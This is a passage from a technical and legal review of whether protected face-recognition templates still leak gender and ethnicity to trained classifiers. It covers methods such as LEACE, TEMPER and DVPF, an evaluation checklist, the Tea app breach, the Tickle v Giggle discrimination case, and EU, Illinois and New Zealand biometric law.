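Attacker training started only after the protection was finished. "Gender accuracy" below means the balanced accuracy of the strongest attacker unless another attacker is named, so guessing gives 50%.

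The strongest attacker varied between tests. Across 196 settings of the earlier protections, counting both gender and ethnicity tests, the neural network was strongest in 127 and the support vector machine in 46. The simple linear classifier was strongest in 14 of the 41 strictest settings of TEMPER. On unprotected templates, a nearest-neighbour attacker was best at inferring gender, with 96.0%.

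Picking the best of several noisy scores pushes the result slightly above 50% even when nothing leaks. To measure this effect, the researchers shuffled the gender labels between people 1,000 times and recalculated the best score each time. The 97.5th percentile of these scores was between 50.0% and 51.4%, depending on the setting. They call any score up to 52.5% "near chance", so a score with that label can still reflect a small leak.

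### Linear erasure

LEACE changes embeddings as little as possible while preventing any linear classifier from inferring a chosen trait. A linear classifier relies on a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers, so it can't use information that appears only in how those numbers relate to each other. Suppose two numbers in an embedding have the same sign for men and opposite signs for women, and each is positive half the time for both groups. The averages are then the same for both groups and no weighted sum separates them, but the sign of the two numbers' product always reveals the gender.

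| Gender accuracy | Linear attacker | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected templates | 65.1% | 95.8% |
| After LEACE | 48.0% | 96.0% |

A designer who tested LEACE only with a linear attacker would conclude that gender was gone, even though the neural network still predicted it as well as before. LEACE's guarantee held, but it covers only linear classifiers. INLP, which repeatedly trains a linear classifier and deletes the direction it uses, had the same weakness, and none of its settings brought gender accuracy below 92%.

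Removing a trait so that nonlinear attackers cannot recover it is harder. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) calls this largely an open problem. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) propose a method that removes the trait gradually and records how much useful information is lost in the process. That record could help a designer decide when further erasure would lose too much useful information.

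### When the training classifier is fooled

Many protections use adversarial training, with a gender classifier as the simulated attacker. Öztürk and colleagues found that this classifier's final score can badly understate how much gender information remains. In one version of their own method, the training classifier had a balanced accuracy of at most 51.8% across four privacy settings. A neural network they trained afterwards on the same templates reached at least 62.2%.

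That version added random noise to each template before passing it to the training classifier, but the final template had no noise. The protection could therefore defeat the classifier by making the numbers in every template very small, so that noise drowned them out. If the noise has variance *σ*² and the *j*-th number varies between faces with variance *v*ⱼ, the noisy template contains at most

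½ Σⱼ log₂(1 + *v*ⱼ/*σ*²)

bits about gender. Dividing every number by 100 divides every *v*ⱼ by 10,000 and brings this limit close to zero. But the system rescales each final template to the same length, which undoes the shrinking. The training classifier then has almost nothing to work with, while the stored template reveals as much as before.

Similarly, an attacker with a converter could recover much of what training seemed to have removed from Song and Shmatikov's censored features. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) also warns that classifiers trained after erasure may still recover a trait.

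An attacker trained after gender has been removed can still miss remaining gender information if the training is careless. At one setting of the noisy version, all templates pointed in nearly the same direction. A neural network trained on the raw numbers classified every test face as male and scored 50.0%. The researchers' main neural network reached 70.4% on the same templates. For that network, they first rescaled each number to have the same spread across faces and gave men and women equal weight in training.

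### Fewer numbers without gender labels

Many protections shorten the template, which by itself removes some information about gender. To test whether a method does better than shortening alone, the researchers used two controls that ignore gender labels. One, principal component analysis (PCA), keeps only the few directions in which embeddings vary most. The other keeps randomly chosen numbers from the template.

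| Template | Gender accuracy | True match rate at a false match rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 numbers | 96.0% | 97.6% |
| PCA, 128 numbers | 93.4% | 97.0% |
| Multi-IVE, 128 numbers | 75.2% | 90.2% |
| PCA, 42 numbers | 70.7% | 92.0% |
| PCA, 22 numbers | 58.4% | 82.3% |

Multi-IVE uses labels to decide which PCA directions to delete. It lowers gender accuracy by 18 points compared with PCA at the same length, but cutting the template to 42 numbers without labels gave both better privacy and better recognition than Multi-IVE.

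At gender accuracies between 54.6% and 91.0%, the two controls also beat four earlier methods (DVPF, IVE, Multi-IVE and PASS) at every setting except three of IVE's. Keeping a random subset of the embedding's numbers did nearly as well as PCA, with true match rates at most six points lower at the same length. A paper that compares its protection only with the full embedding could therefore attribute an effect of shortening the embedding to its use of gender labels.

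The controls fail when the goal is to reduce an attacker to guessing gender, because their true match rate was at most 5.1% by the time their gender accuracy reached 52.5%.

### Templates that all look alike

A protection could also give everyone the same template. No attacker could infer gender from it, and no system could recognise anybody.

Two earlier methods came close to this at their strongest settings. One is DVPF, from *Deep Privacy Funnel Model* (2024), which reports that an attacker's gender accuracy approaches 50% as the privacy setting rises and describes this as random guessing. When Öztürk and colleagues ran the public code at its strongest setting, the best attacker scored 50.5%. But the average similarity between templates was 0.995 (identical templates score 1), whether the two pictures showed the same person or two strangers. Without protection, these two averages differ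 by 0.741. With DVPF, the true match rate was below 0.1%, no better than accepting pairs at random.

PFRNet collapsed in the same way at its strongest setting. At a weaker DVPF setting, a small difference between the averages remained and the true match rate was 8.2%. The researchers shortened DVPF's training schedule and tested a different output of the network than its designers had, so the original may do somewhat better. DVPF's designers measured recognition at a false match rate of 10%, where the system accepts one stranger in ten, and this lenient threshold makes damage to recognition easier to overlook.

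### What near-chance gender accuracy costs

TEMPER multiplies the embedding by a table of weights to get a shorter template, usually of 22 to 128 numbers. The weights start as the ones PCA would choose, and training then adjusts them with two main aims.

One aim is to make a gender classifier as uncertain as possible, ideally giving 50% to each answer. This is safer than making the classifier wrong, since an attacker can reverse wrong answers. The other aim is to prevent collapse. For two pictures of the same person with embeddings *x* and *x*′ and templates *r* and *r*′, training penalises

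(*r*·*r*′ − *x*·*x*′)²,

the squared difference between their similarity after the change and before it. If every template were the same, *r*·*r*′ would be 1 for all pairs, and the penalty would be positive unless the two original embeddings were already identical. Two smaller additions are an autoencoder, which tries to reconstruct the original embedding, and a memory of earlier templates on which the classifier keeps practising.

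The next table gives each method's highest true match rate, at a false match rate of 0.1%, among settings that kept gender accuracy below a limit. Unprotected templates have a true match rate of 97.6%.

| Method | Gender accuracy at most 52.5% | At most 60% | At most 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEMPER | 82.4% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| FaRM | 76.7% | 80.0% | 84.6% |
| PE-MIU | 64.7% | 87.9% | 94.6% |
| Multi-IVE | 15.7% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
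| DVPF | 8.2% | 32.7% | 65.8% |
| PCA alone | 5.1% | 82.3% | 82.3% |
| IVE | – | 79.3% | 87.2% |
| PFRNet | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LEACE, INLP, PASS, SensitiveNets | – | – | – |

A dash means that no setting reached the limit. When TEMPER is set so that gender accuracy is near chance, the system rejects 17.6% of same-person pairs, up from 2.4%. At a stricter false match rate of 0.01%, the true match rate falls from 96.3% to 71.0%. On LFW's easier pairs, accuracy falls only from 99.8% to 97.2%, so reporting only LFW results would understate the loss in face-matching accuracy.

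Most of the loss in true match rate comes from removing the last traces of gender, and the result depends heavily on the exact limit set for gender accuracy. Raising that limit from 52.5% to 55% increases TEMPER's true match rate to 92.1%. Another setting kept a true match rate of 88.2%, but its gender accuracy was slightly above the 52.5% limit, though it rounds to the same figure.

The comparison is somewhat biased in TEMPER's favour, because the researchers chose each method's best settings on the test data and tried 35 settings of TEMPER for gender, but only 15 of FaRM and five of PE-MIU. TEMPER's lead held up when they resampled the test subjects, though resampling doesn't correct for the number of settings tried. PE-MIU's figures should also be treated with caution. In the earlier tests, which used a different recognition network, matching with PE-MIU's own comparison method recovered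 gender about 90% of the time.

In TEMPER too, shortening the template to 22 numbers with PCA alone accounts for more than 80% of the fall in gender accuracy. Training accounts for the rest, and it matters more for longer templates. Replacing the PCA starting point with random weights in a 42-number template raised gender accuracy from 51.7% to 65.8%. In a simplified version without the autoencoder or the memory, the penalty against collapse raised the true match rate from 70.9% to 84.0%.

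### Attackers with more suitable training data

The near-chance gender accuracy in these tests applies only to attackers trained on VGGFace2. IJB-C contains different people and many video frames, so an attacker with labelled templates from a source similar to IJB-C might do better. To test this, the researchers split the people in the test collections into halves, trained attackers on one half and tested them on the other.

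One TEMPER setting with 42 numbers rose from 51.7% to 53.6%, above the near-chance limit, while a setting with 22 numbers stayed below the limit. The original result for gender therefore mostly holds.

The claim does not hold for ethnicity, which the researchers tested with four groups, so that guessing gives 25% accuracy. With attackers trained on VGGFace2, TEMPER could keep accuracy within their near-chance limit of 27.5%. With the better-placed attackers, every setting they tested exceeded this limit. In one setting, accuracy rose from 36.2% to 53.4%, and TEMPER leaked more than competing methods it had previously beaten. Tests with the original attackers had greatly underestimated how much TEMPER's templates revealed.

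### Other template defences

Several recent defences rely on secret keys. *Shielding Latent Face Representations From Privacy Attacks* (Kaushik, Yalavarthi and colleagues, 2025) first tests PolyProtect, which scrambles an embedding using polynomials whose coefficients differ for each user. It then combines PolyProtect with homomorphic encryption and compression from 512 to 64 numbers. The table shows the results for ArcFace on CelebSet, which covers 80 celebrities.

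| Protection | Right person identified | Gender accuracy | Age accuracy, four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.42% | 98.12% | 87.68% |
| PolyProtect | 99.42% | 97.35% | 85.00% |
| Random noise | 1.28% | 49.49% | 59.23% |
| Compression and PolyProtect | 97.00% | 96.32% | 87.32% |
| Compression, encryption and PolyProtect | 96.95% | 52.22% | 6.12% |

These are plain accuracies, and always guessing the most common answer would score 52.5% on gender and 59.8% on age. PolyProtect hid almost nothing about gender. The noise hid gender only by destroying recognition as well.

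The apparent success of encryption in the last row comes from a very weak test. The attacker was a support vector machine trained on the characters of the encrypted file, without the key. Sound encryption makes such a file look random, so the attacker's failure was predictable. Its 6.12% accuracy on age was far worse than always guessing the most common age group, which shows how uninformative this attacker was. Yet that result gives a near-perfect suppression rate of 0.93.

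If someone stole the private key, only compression and PolyProtect would still protect the template, and gender accuracy for that combination is 96.32% in the table. The encryption is also slow. Comparing two encrypted 64-number templates took about 1.1 seconds, several hundred times as long as in the system that *FaceLinkGen* cites.

*Cancelable Face Biometrics With Soft-Biometric Privacy Enhancement* (Melzi, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues, 2025) first uses Multi-IVE to remove information about sex, age and ethnicity from face templates, then scrambles what is left with a key for each user. The first step is meant to protect these traits even if the keys are stolen. One of the three scrambling methods multiplies the template by a random matrix and keeps only whether each result is above or below a threshold. In tests with and without the keys, attackers who had them inferred the traits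 less accurately when Multi-IVE was applied before scrambling than when it was not, and recognition did not get worse. PCA alone beat Multi-IVE in the *TEMPER* comparison, so shortening the templates with PCA would be a natural control here too.

*FaceCloak* (2025) describes another protected template, which takes up half as much memory as an ArcFace embedding. Its designers tested it on LFW and a second collection, and report that it suppresses gender and provably preserves matching. Because matching survives, the attack of Osorio-Roig and colleagues is an obvious way to test the gender claim. The attack's success would depend on whether the attacker can make templates that are comparable with the stolen one.

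*A Responsible Face Recognition Approach for Small and Mid-Scale Systems* describes MOTE, a system that keeps a small neural network for each user instead of storing a template. An attacker therefore has no list of numbers to classify, though recognition is somewhat weaker than with ordinary templates. MOTE's designers report that the networks' decisions hid gender well. But the networks still respond to pictures, and Struppek and colleagues inferred people's gender from a model's scores alone, so a thorough test would also use the raw scores, if an attacker could get them.

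Results can differ greatly between kinds of data. *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident* (2026) applied protections developed for faces and voices to recordings of speech, gaze, typing and walking. Gender accuracy fell from 86.1% to 52.1% for one voice recognition network, with little effect on recognition, and from 94.8% to 57.0% for another. PASS, which never brought gender accuracy on faces below about 91% in *TEMPER*, gave the largest reduction of four methods on one set of eye-movement data. A protection that works on voices or gaze therefore needs to be tested on faces before anyone uses it for them.

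### A checklist

Someone who wants to claim that a template no longer reveals gender could work through these steps:

1. Finish the protection before training any attacker, and disregard the score of the classifier that helped to train it.
2. Let the attacker run the protection program on labelled photographs. If it uses keys, test again with the keys stolen.
3. Include linear, nonlinear and nearest-neighbour attackers, and match templates with the system's own comparison as well. Report the strongest result.
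4. Check that each attacker can infer gender from unprotected templates. If it can't, repair it or leave it out.
5. Train some attackers on data from the same source as the test data, but on different people.
6. Shorten the embedding without using gender labels, and compare recognition at the same gender accuracy.
7. For the same setting, report the true match rate at a false match rate of 0.1% or lower, with the average similarity scores for same-person and different-person pairs.
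8. Choose the privacy setting on separate data, not on the people in the final test.
9. Shuffle the gender labels between people many times to find out how high the best attacker scores by luck. Call a result "chance" only if it falls within that range.

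## What harm these inferences do and what the law covers

Someone who identifies a person from a photograph can look for them at home, at work or under another account name. Gender alone usually isn't enough to find the person, but it still lets others show them different adverts, charge them more or refuse to serve them.

Inferring gender can do harm whether the inference is right or wrong. If a recruitment site hid engineering jobs from every account whose photograph was classified as female, a more accurate classifier would hide them from more women. A women's service that turned away everyone its software classified as male would exclude the women the software misclassified. It would also misgender those women, meaning treat them as a gender they are not.

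### Identity exposed: the Tea breach

Tea is a women-only US app whose users anonymously share warnings about men they might date. It collected selfies and identity documents to verify accounts. In July 2025 the company confirmed that hackers had obtained about 72,000 images. *The Tea app was intended to help women date safely* (Wiseman, 2025) reports that about 13,000 of these were verification selfies or photo IDs, and the other 59,000 came from posts, comments and direct messages. The company said the breach affected only people who had joined before February 2024 and exposed no email addresses or phone numbers.

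The BBC's *My ex stalked me, so I joined a 'dating safety' app* reports that the images then appeared on the message board 4chan, although the company was supposed to have deleted the verification pictures immediately. Somebody built a website that showed two women's selfies at a time, asked visitors which they preferred, and published a "top 50" and a "bottom 50". Two online maps showed 33,000 pins that supposedly marked users' locations. One woman, whose former boyfriend had stalked her, found her exact address on a map. Her name was not attached to it, but she moved in with relatives because she was afraid he would find her.

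The addresses probably did not come from the faces. Willison, in *Official statement from Tea on their data leak*, notes that many of the photographs contained location data, which phones can store in a picture file. Michigan Public (2025) reports that online trolls claimed to have made a map from such data. The map had far more pins than there were verification images, so if the claim is true, many of the locations must have come from other pictures. A test of face templates would not detect this leak.

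The company needed only a yes or a no to decide whether to admit someone, but by keeping the picture, it also kept a way to identify the person. If it had stored only the answer, the hackers could still have learned that an account belonged to a woman, which everyone already knew, but they would have had no verification selfies to publish.

US courts have not settled whether exposure of this kind is enough to sue over. *Tea Dating Advice*, a case page by the consumer group Truth in Advertising, lists several pending class actions that a federal court in California combined in September 2025. In January 2026 the company asked the court to dismiss the users' amended complaint. According to MLex's *Tea dating app moves to dismiss amended privacy complaint related to breach* (2026), the company argued that the users rely on speculative future harms and have suffered no concrete injury.

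### Gender inferred: Tickle v Giggle for Girls

Giggle for Girls was an Australian social app for women, with about 20,000 users by September 2021. Applicants gave a phone number and took a selfie, and software from Kairos checked whether the face looked female. In *Tickle v Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd (No 2)*, the trial judge, Bromwich (2024), records that the software "purportedly" detected gender with 94% accuracy. The founder, Sall Grover, said she chose that level so that a poor photograph would be less likely to keep a woman out, while the software would still reject most men.

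How well software with 94% accuracy works also depends on who applies. Suppose 900 men and 100 women apply, and the software classifies 94% of each group correctly. It admits 94 women and 54 men, so more than a third of the new members are men, and it turns away six women. Grover evidently expected some men to get through, since she and two others also checked the selfies of people the software had admitted.

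Roxanne Tickle is a trans woman whose Queensland birth certificate records her sex as female. The software admitted her in February 2021. Around September, Grover looked at the selfie, decided it showed a man, and blocked her. Whether the software made a mistake depends on which label is treated as correct. The classification matched Tickle's gender identity and birth certificate, but not the company's policy of counting only sex at birth.

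The case has been through three stages.

| Date | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 23 August 2024 | Federal Court, one judge | Indirect discrimination; A$10,000 |
| 15 May 2026 | Full Court of the Federal Court, three judges | Direct discrimination, twice; A$20,000 |
| 10 September 2026 | High Court | Permission to appeal refused |

Australia's Sex Discrimination Act prohibits treating someone worse because of a protected trait or a characteristic that people associate with it (direct discrimination). It also prohibits imposing a condition on everyone that disadvantages people with the trait (indirect discrimination). Bromwich rejected the direct claim because the evidence did not show that Grover knew Tickle was transgender. He found indirect discrimination because requiring users to look like cisgender women (women registered female at birth) disadvantages trans women.

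On appeal in *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle*, Perry, Abraham and Kennett (2026) held that the discrimination was direct. The Act's definition of gender identity includes "appearance or mannerisms", so Grover discriminated when she excluded Tickle for looking male, whether or not she knew that Tickle was transgender. Perry pointed out that requiring knowledge would protect anyone who denied that trans women are women. The judges found that Grover discriminated a second time when she refused to restore the account after looking at the selfie again.

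Giggle argued that it would have excluded a man too, so it had not treated Tickle worse than anybody else. The judges instead compared her with a cisgender woman, whom the app would have admitted. Giggle also relied on an exception for measures that promote equality between men and women. The judges held that this exception does not excuse discrimination on the separate ground of gender identity.

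The High Court saw "no reason to doubt" that reading of the exception. Law and Religion Australia's *Routine name check of transgender person unlawful* (2026), which argues that the Full Court was wrong, explains that such a refusal sets no precedent. The Full Court's decision still binds lower federal courts, and the High Court could consider the meaning of "sex" in another case.

### What the judges decided about the software

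None of the courts ruled that classifying gender from a selfie is unlawful. The software had let Tickle in, and both rulings against Giggle concern a person's later decision to remove her.

After the appeal ruling, a company whose software rejects someone probably couldn't defend a direct discrimination claim by pointing out that its classifier doesn't detect who is transgender. But the judges also relied on Giggle's policy of excluding trans women. If a company welcomed trans women and its software rejected some of them by mistake, a court might treat that as indirect discrimination.

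The difference between direct and indirect discrimination matters because a company can defend an indirectly discriminatory condition by proving that it is reasonable. Under the Act, courts must consider how large the disadvantage is, whether the company could reduce it, and whether it is proportionate to the aim. Error rates for each group would be obvious evidence. Equality Australia, an advocacy group that took part in the appeal, notes in its *Giggle v Tickle case summary* (2026) that direct discrimination has no such defence. The group also interprets the ruling as protecting cisgender women who look masculine, whom a classifier might also reject.

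Other countries may decide differently. In *For Women Scotland* (2025), the UK Supreme Court held that "sex" in Britain's Equality Act means biological sex.

### When EU data protection law treats a face as biometric data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information about an identifiable person, which includes most face photographs. Its Article 9 prohibits processing "special categories" of data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent.

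Article 9 of the GDPR treats biometric data as a special category only when the purpose is to identify someone uniquely. Article 4(14) defines biometric data as personal data that result from specific technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics and that "allow or confirm the unique identification" of that person. Under Recital 51, part of the law's explanatory introduction, photographs do not automatically qualify.

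The templates that an office door uses to recognise employees are therefore biometric data and fall under Article 9, while a folder of wedding pictures is not biometric data. It is less clear whether Article 9's rule on biometric data covers a shop that computes an embedding only to estimate a visitor's gender. The embedding may meet the definition of biometric data because it could allow identification, but the rule may not apply because the shop isn't using it to identify anyone.

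The definition also sets no accuracy threshold. Song and Shmatikov's attacker used a gender classifier's internal features to pick the right person out of 500 in about a third of cases. The GDPR does not specify whether that is enough for the features to "allow" unique identification.

Article 9 separately covers data that reveal certain traits, including racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation. Gender is not one of them. If a company infers both ethnicity and gender from the same template, only the inferred ethnicity is special category data.

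Gender can still help reveal a trait that is on Article 9's list. In a 2022 case about published declarations by Lithuanian officials, the EU's Court of Justice held that a partner's name can reveal sexual orientation, and that Article 9 applies when it does. By the same reasoning, Article 9 could also cover inferring the genders of two people in a picture known to show a couple. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the court held that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct.

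Even where Article 9 does not apply, a company needs a legal basis for processing someone's gender and may not collect more data than it needs. In *Mousse* (2025), the Court of Justice considered a French rail company that made customers choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame" when buying tickets online. It held that the company did not need this information to sell a ticket or to address customers politely. A company that infers gender from a face to personalise its messages would face a similar objection.

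People can also demand that an organisation correct inaccurate data about them. In *Deldits* (2025), the EU Court of Justice held that Hungary could not require proof of surgery before correcting a trans man's recorded gender in its asylum register. Someone misgendered by a classifier might rely on the same right if the organisation stores the result.

### Biometric categorisation under the EU AI Act

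The EU's AI Act covers systems that analyse faces without trying to identify anyone, because its definition of biometric data omits the GDPR's condition about unique identification. Article 3(40) defines a biometric categorisation system as one that assigns people to categories based on their biometric data, and Recital 16 lists sex as an example of a category. The definition excludes features that are ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons, such as a filter that shows shoppers how a product would look on their face.

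Article 5(1)(g) bans systems that categorise individual people from biometric data to infer any of these:

- race;
- political opinions;
- trade union membership;
- religious or philosophical beliefs;
- sex life or sexual orientation.

The ban's list of attributes does not include gender, so it does not cover software like Giggle's. It would cover a commercial program that claimed to detect gay people from their selfies, however badly the program worked. The ban doesn't apply to labelling or filtering lawfully acquired image collections, and the Act exempts systems that exist only for scientific research, so researchers can still test whether a template leaks ethnicity.

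Article 50(3) does cover gender. Anyone who uses a biometric categorisation system must tell the people exposed to it that it is operating, except for some law enforcement uses. An advertising screen that guesses the gender of passers-by would need a notice.

It is less clear whether inferring gender counts as "high-risk". High-risk uses must meet requirements on data quality, accuracy, documentation and human oversight. Annex III includes categorisation by "sensitive or protected attributes", and sex is a protected attribute in EU discrimination law, which suggests that the annex covers gender classifiers. But Recital 54 describes the relevant traits as those protected by Article 9 of the GDPR, and that would exclude gender.

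The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for both the duty to inform people and the high-risk rules in Annex III. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those high-risk rules, to 2 December 2027 at the latest. The proposal did not change the dates for the ban or the duty to inform people. The Act's current consolidated text shows whether the high-risk date has changed.

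### Illinois and New Zealand

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, passed in 2008, requires a private company to get a person's written consent before it collects a "scan of hand or face geometry". People can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation or $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one, and in 2019 the state's supreme court held that they don't have to show any harm beyond the violation itself. That gives them a large advantage over the users of Tea, whose opponent argues that they have suffered no concrete injury.

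The law excludes photographs and demographic data from its definition of a biometric identifier, and it does not restrict inferring gender as such. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the law did not cover the "face signatures" Facebook computed from uploaded pictures of people who had no account, because Facebook could not use those signatures to identify anyone.

A face embedding can identify a person only if the gallery it is compared with includes a named picture of them. Even without one, the embedding may still reveal the person's gender.

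New Zealand's Biometric Processing Privacy Code restricts the use of biometrics to infer traits that the country's Human Rights Act protects, including sex and ethnicity, with exceptions for purposes such as accessibility. The privacy commissioner issued the code in 2025. It took effect on 3 November that year and gave organisations already using biometrics until 3 August 2026 to comply.

| Rule | When it applies | Gender inferred from a face |
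|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 9, biometric data | The purpose is to identify someone uniquely | Not covered by itself |
| GDPR, Article 9, listed traits | The data reveal a listed trait, such as ethnic origin | Not listed |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(g) | A system infers a listed trait, such as race | Not banned |
| AI Act, Article 50(3) | A system sorts people into biometric categories | People must be told |
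| Illinois | A company collects a scan of face geometry | Not covered by itself |
| New Zealand | An organisation infers a protected trait | Restricted |
| Australia, Sex Discrimination Act | Someone treats a person worse because of gender identity | Unlawful if it leads to such treatment |

### What a benchmark score can show a regulator

Article 9 of the GDPR still applies to TEMPER's templates because their purpose is to recognise people, even though they can keep an attacker's accuracy at guessing gender close to chance. A company with such templates therefore can't show a regulator that they are no longer biometric data by reporting a gender accuracy close to 50%.

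To support the claim, the company would need to show that attackers who know how the protection works score low on identification and verification. It should also compare protected pictures with each other, since a method such as PerceptFace can give each person a consistent false identity. Recital 26 of the GDPR counts "singling out" as a way of identifying someone, so a company that can follow a nameless person from picture to picture may still be processing personal data.

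A low identification score does not prove that nobody can profile the people shown. A program that sorted FALCO's replacement faces by gender could reproduce much of the profiling possible with the originals.

Ethnicity scores matter more than gender scores for the traits listed in Article 9. They can also show a much larger leak, as they did for TEMPER once attackers had more suitable training data. A regulator who saw only the gender results would have missed the larger leak.

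Low leakage scores also go out of date as attacks improve. DecoyFace did well in its designers' tests, but the attack in *FaceLinkGen* later showed that it hid far less about identity than they had reported. Under Recital 26, whether a person is identifiable depends on the means somebody is reasonably likely to use, taking account of cost, time and advances in technology, so regulators could reasonably ask for new tests when better attacks appear.

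Average accuracy is of little use in a discrimination case. A court considering whether a women's app had imposed a reasonable condition would want to know how often the software rejects trans women, darker-skinned women or women with short hair. CelebA and LFW do not label who is transgender, so neither can be used to measure the rejection rate for trans women.

Low accuracy can even strengthen the case against a company that acts on a gender classifier's output. A classifier that is right only half the time reveals almost nothing about the people it classifies, but an app that used it to admit only women could turn away half of the women who apply.
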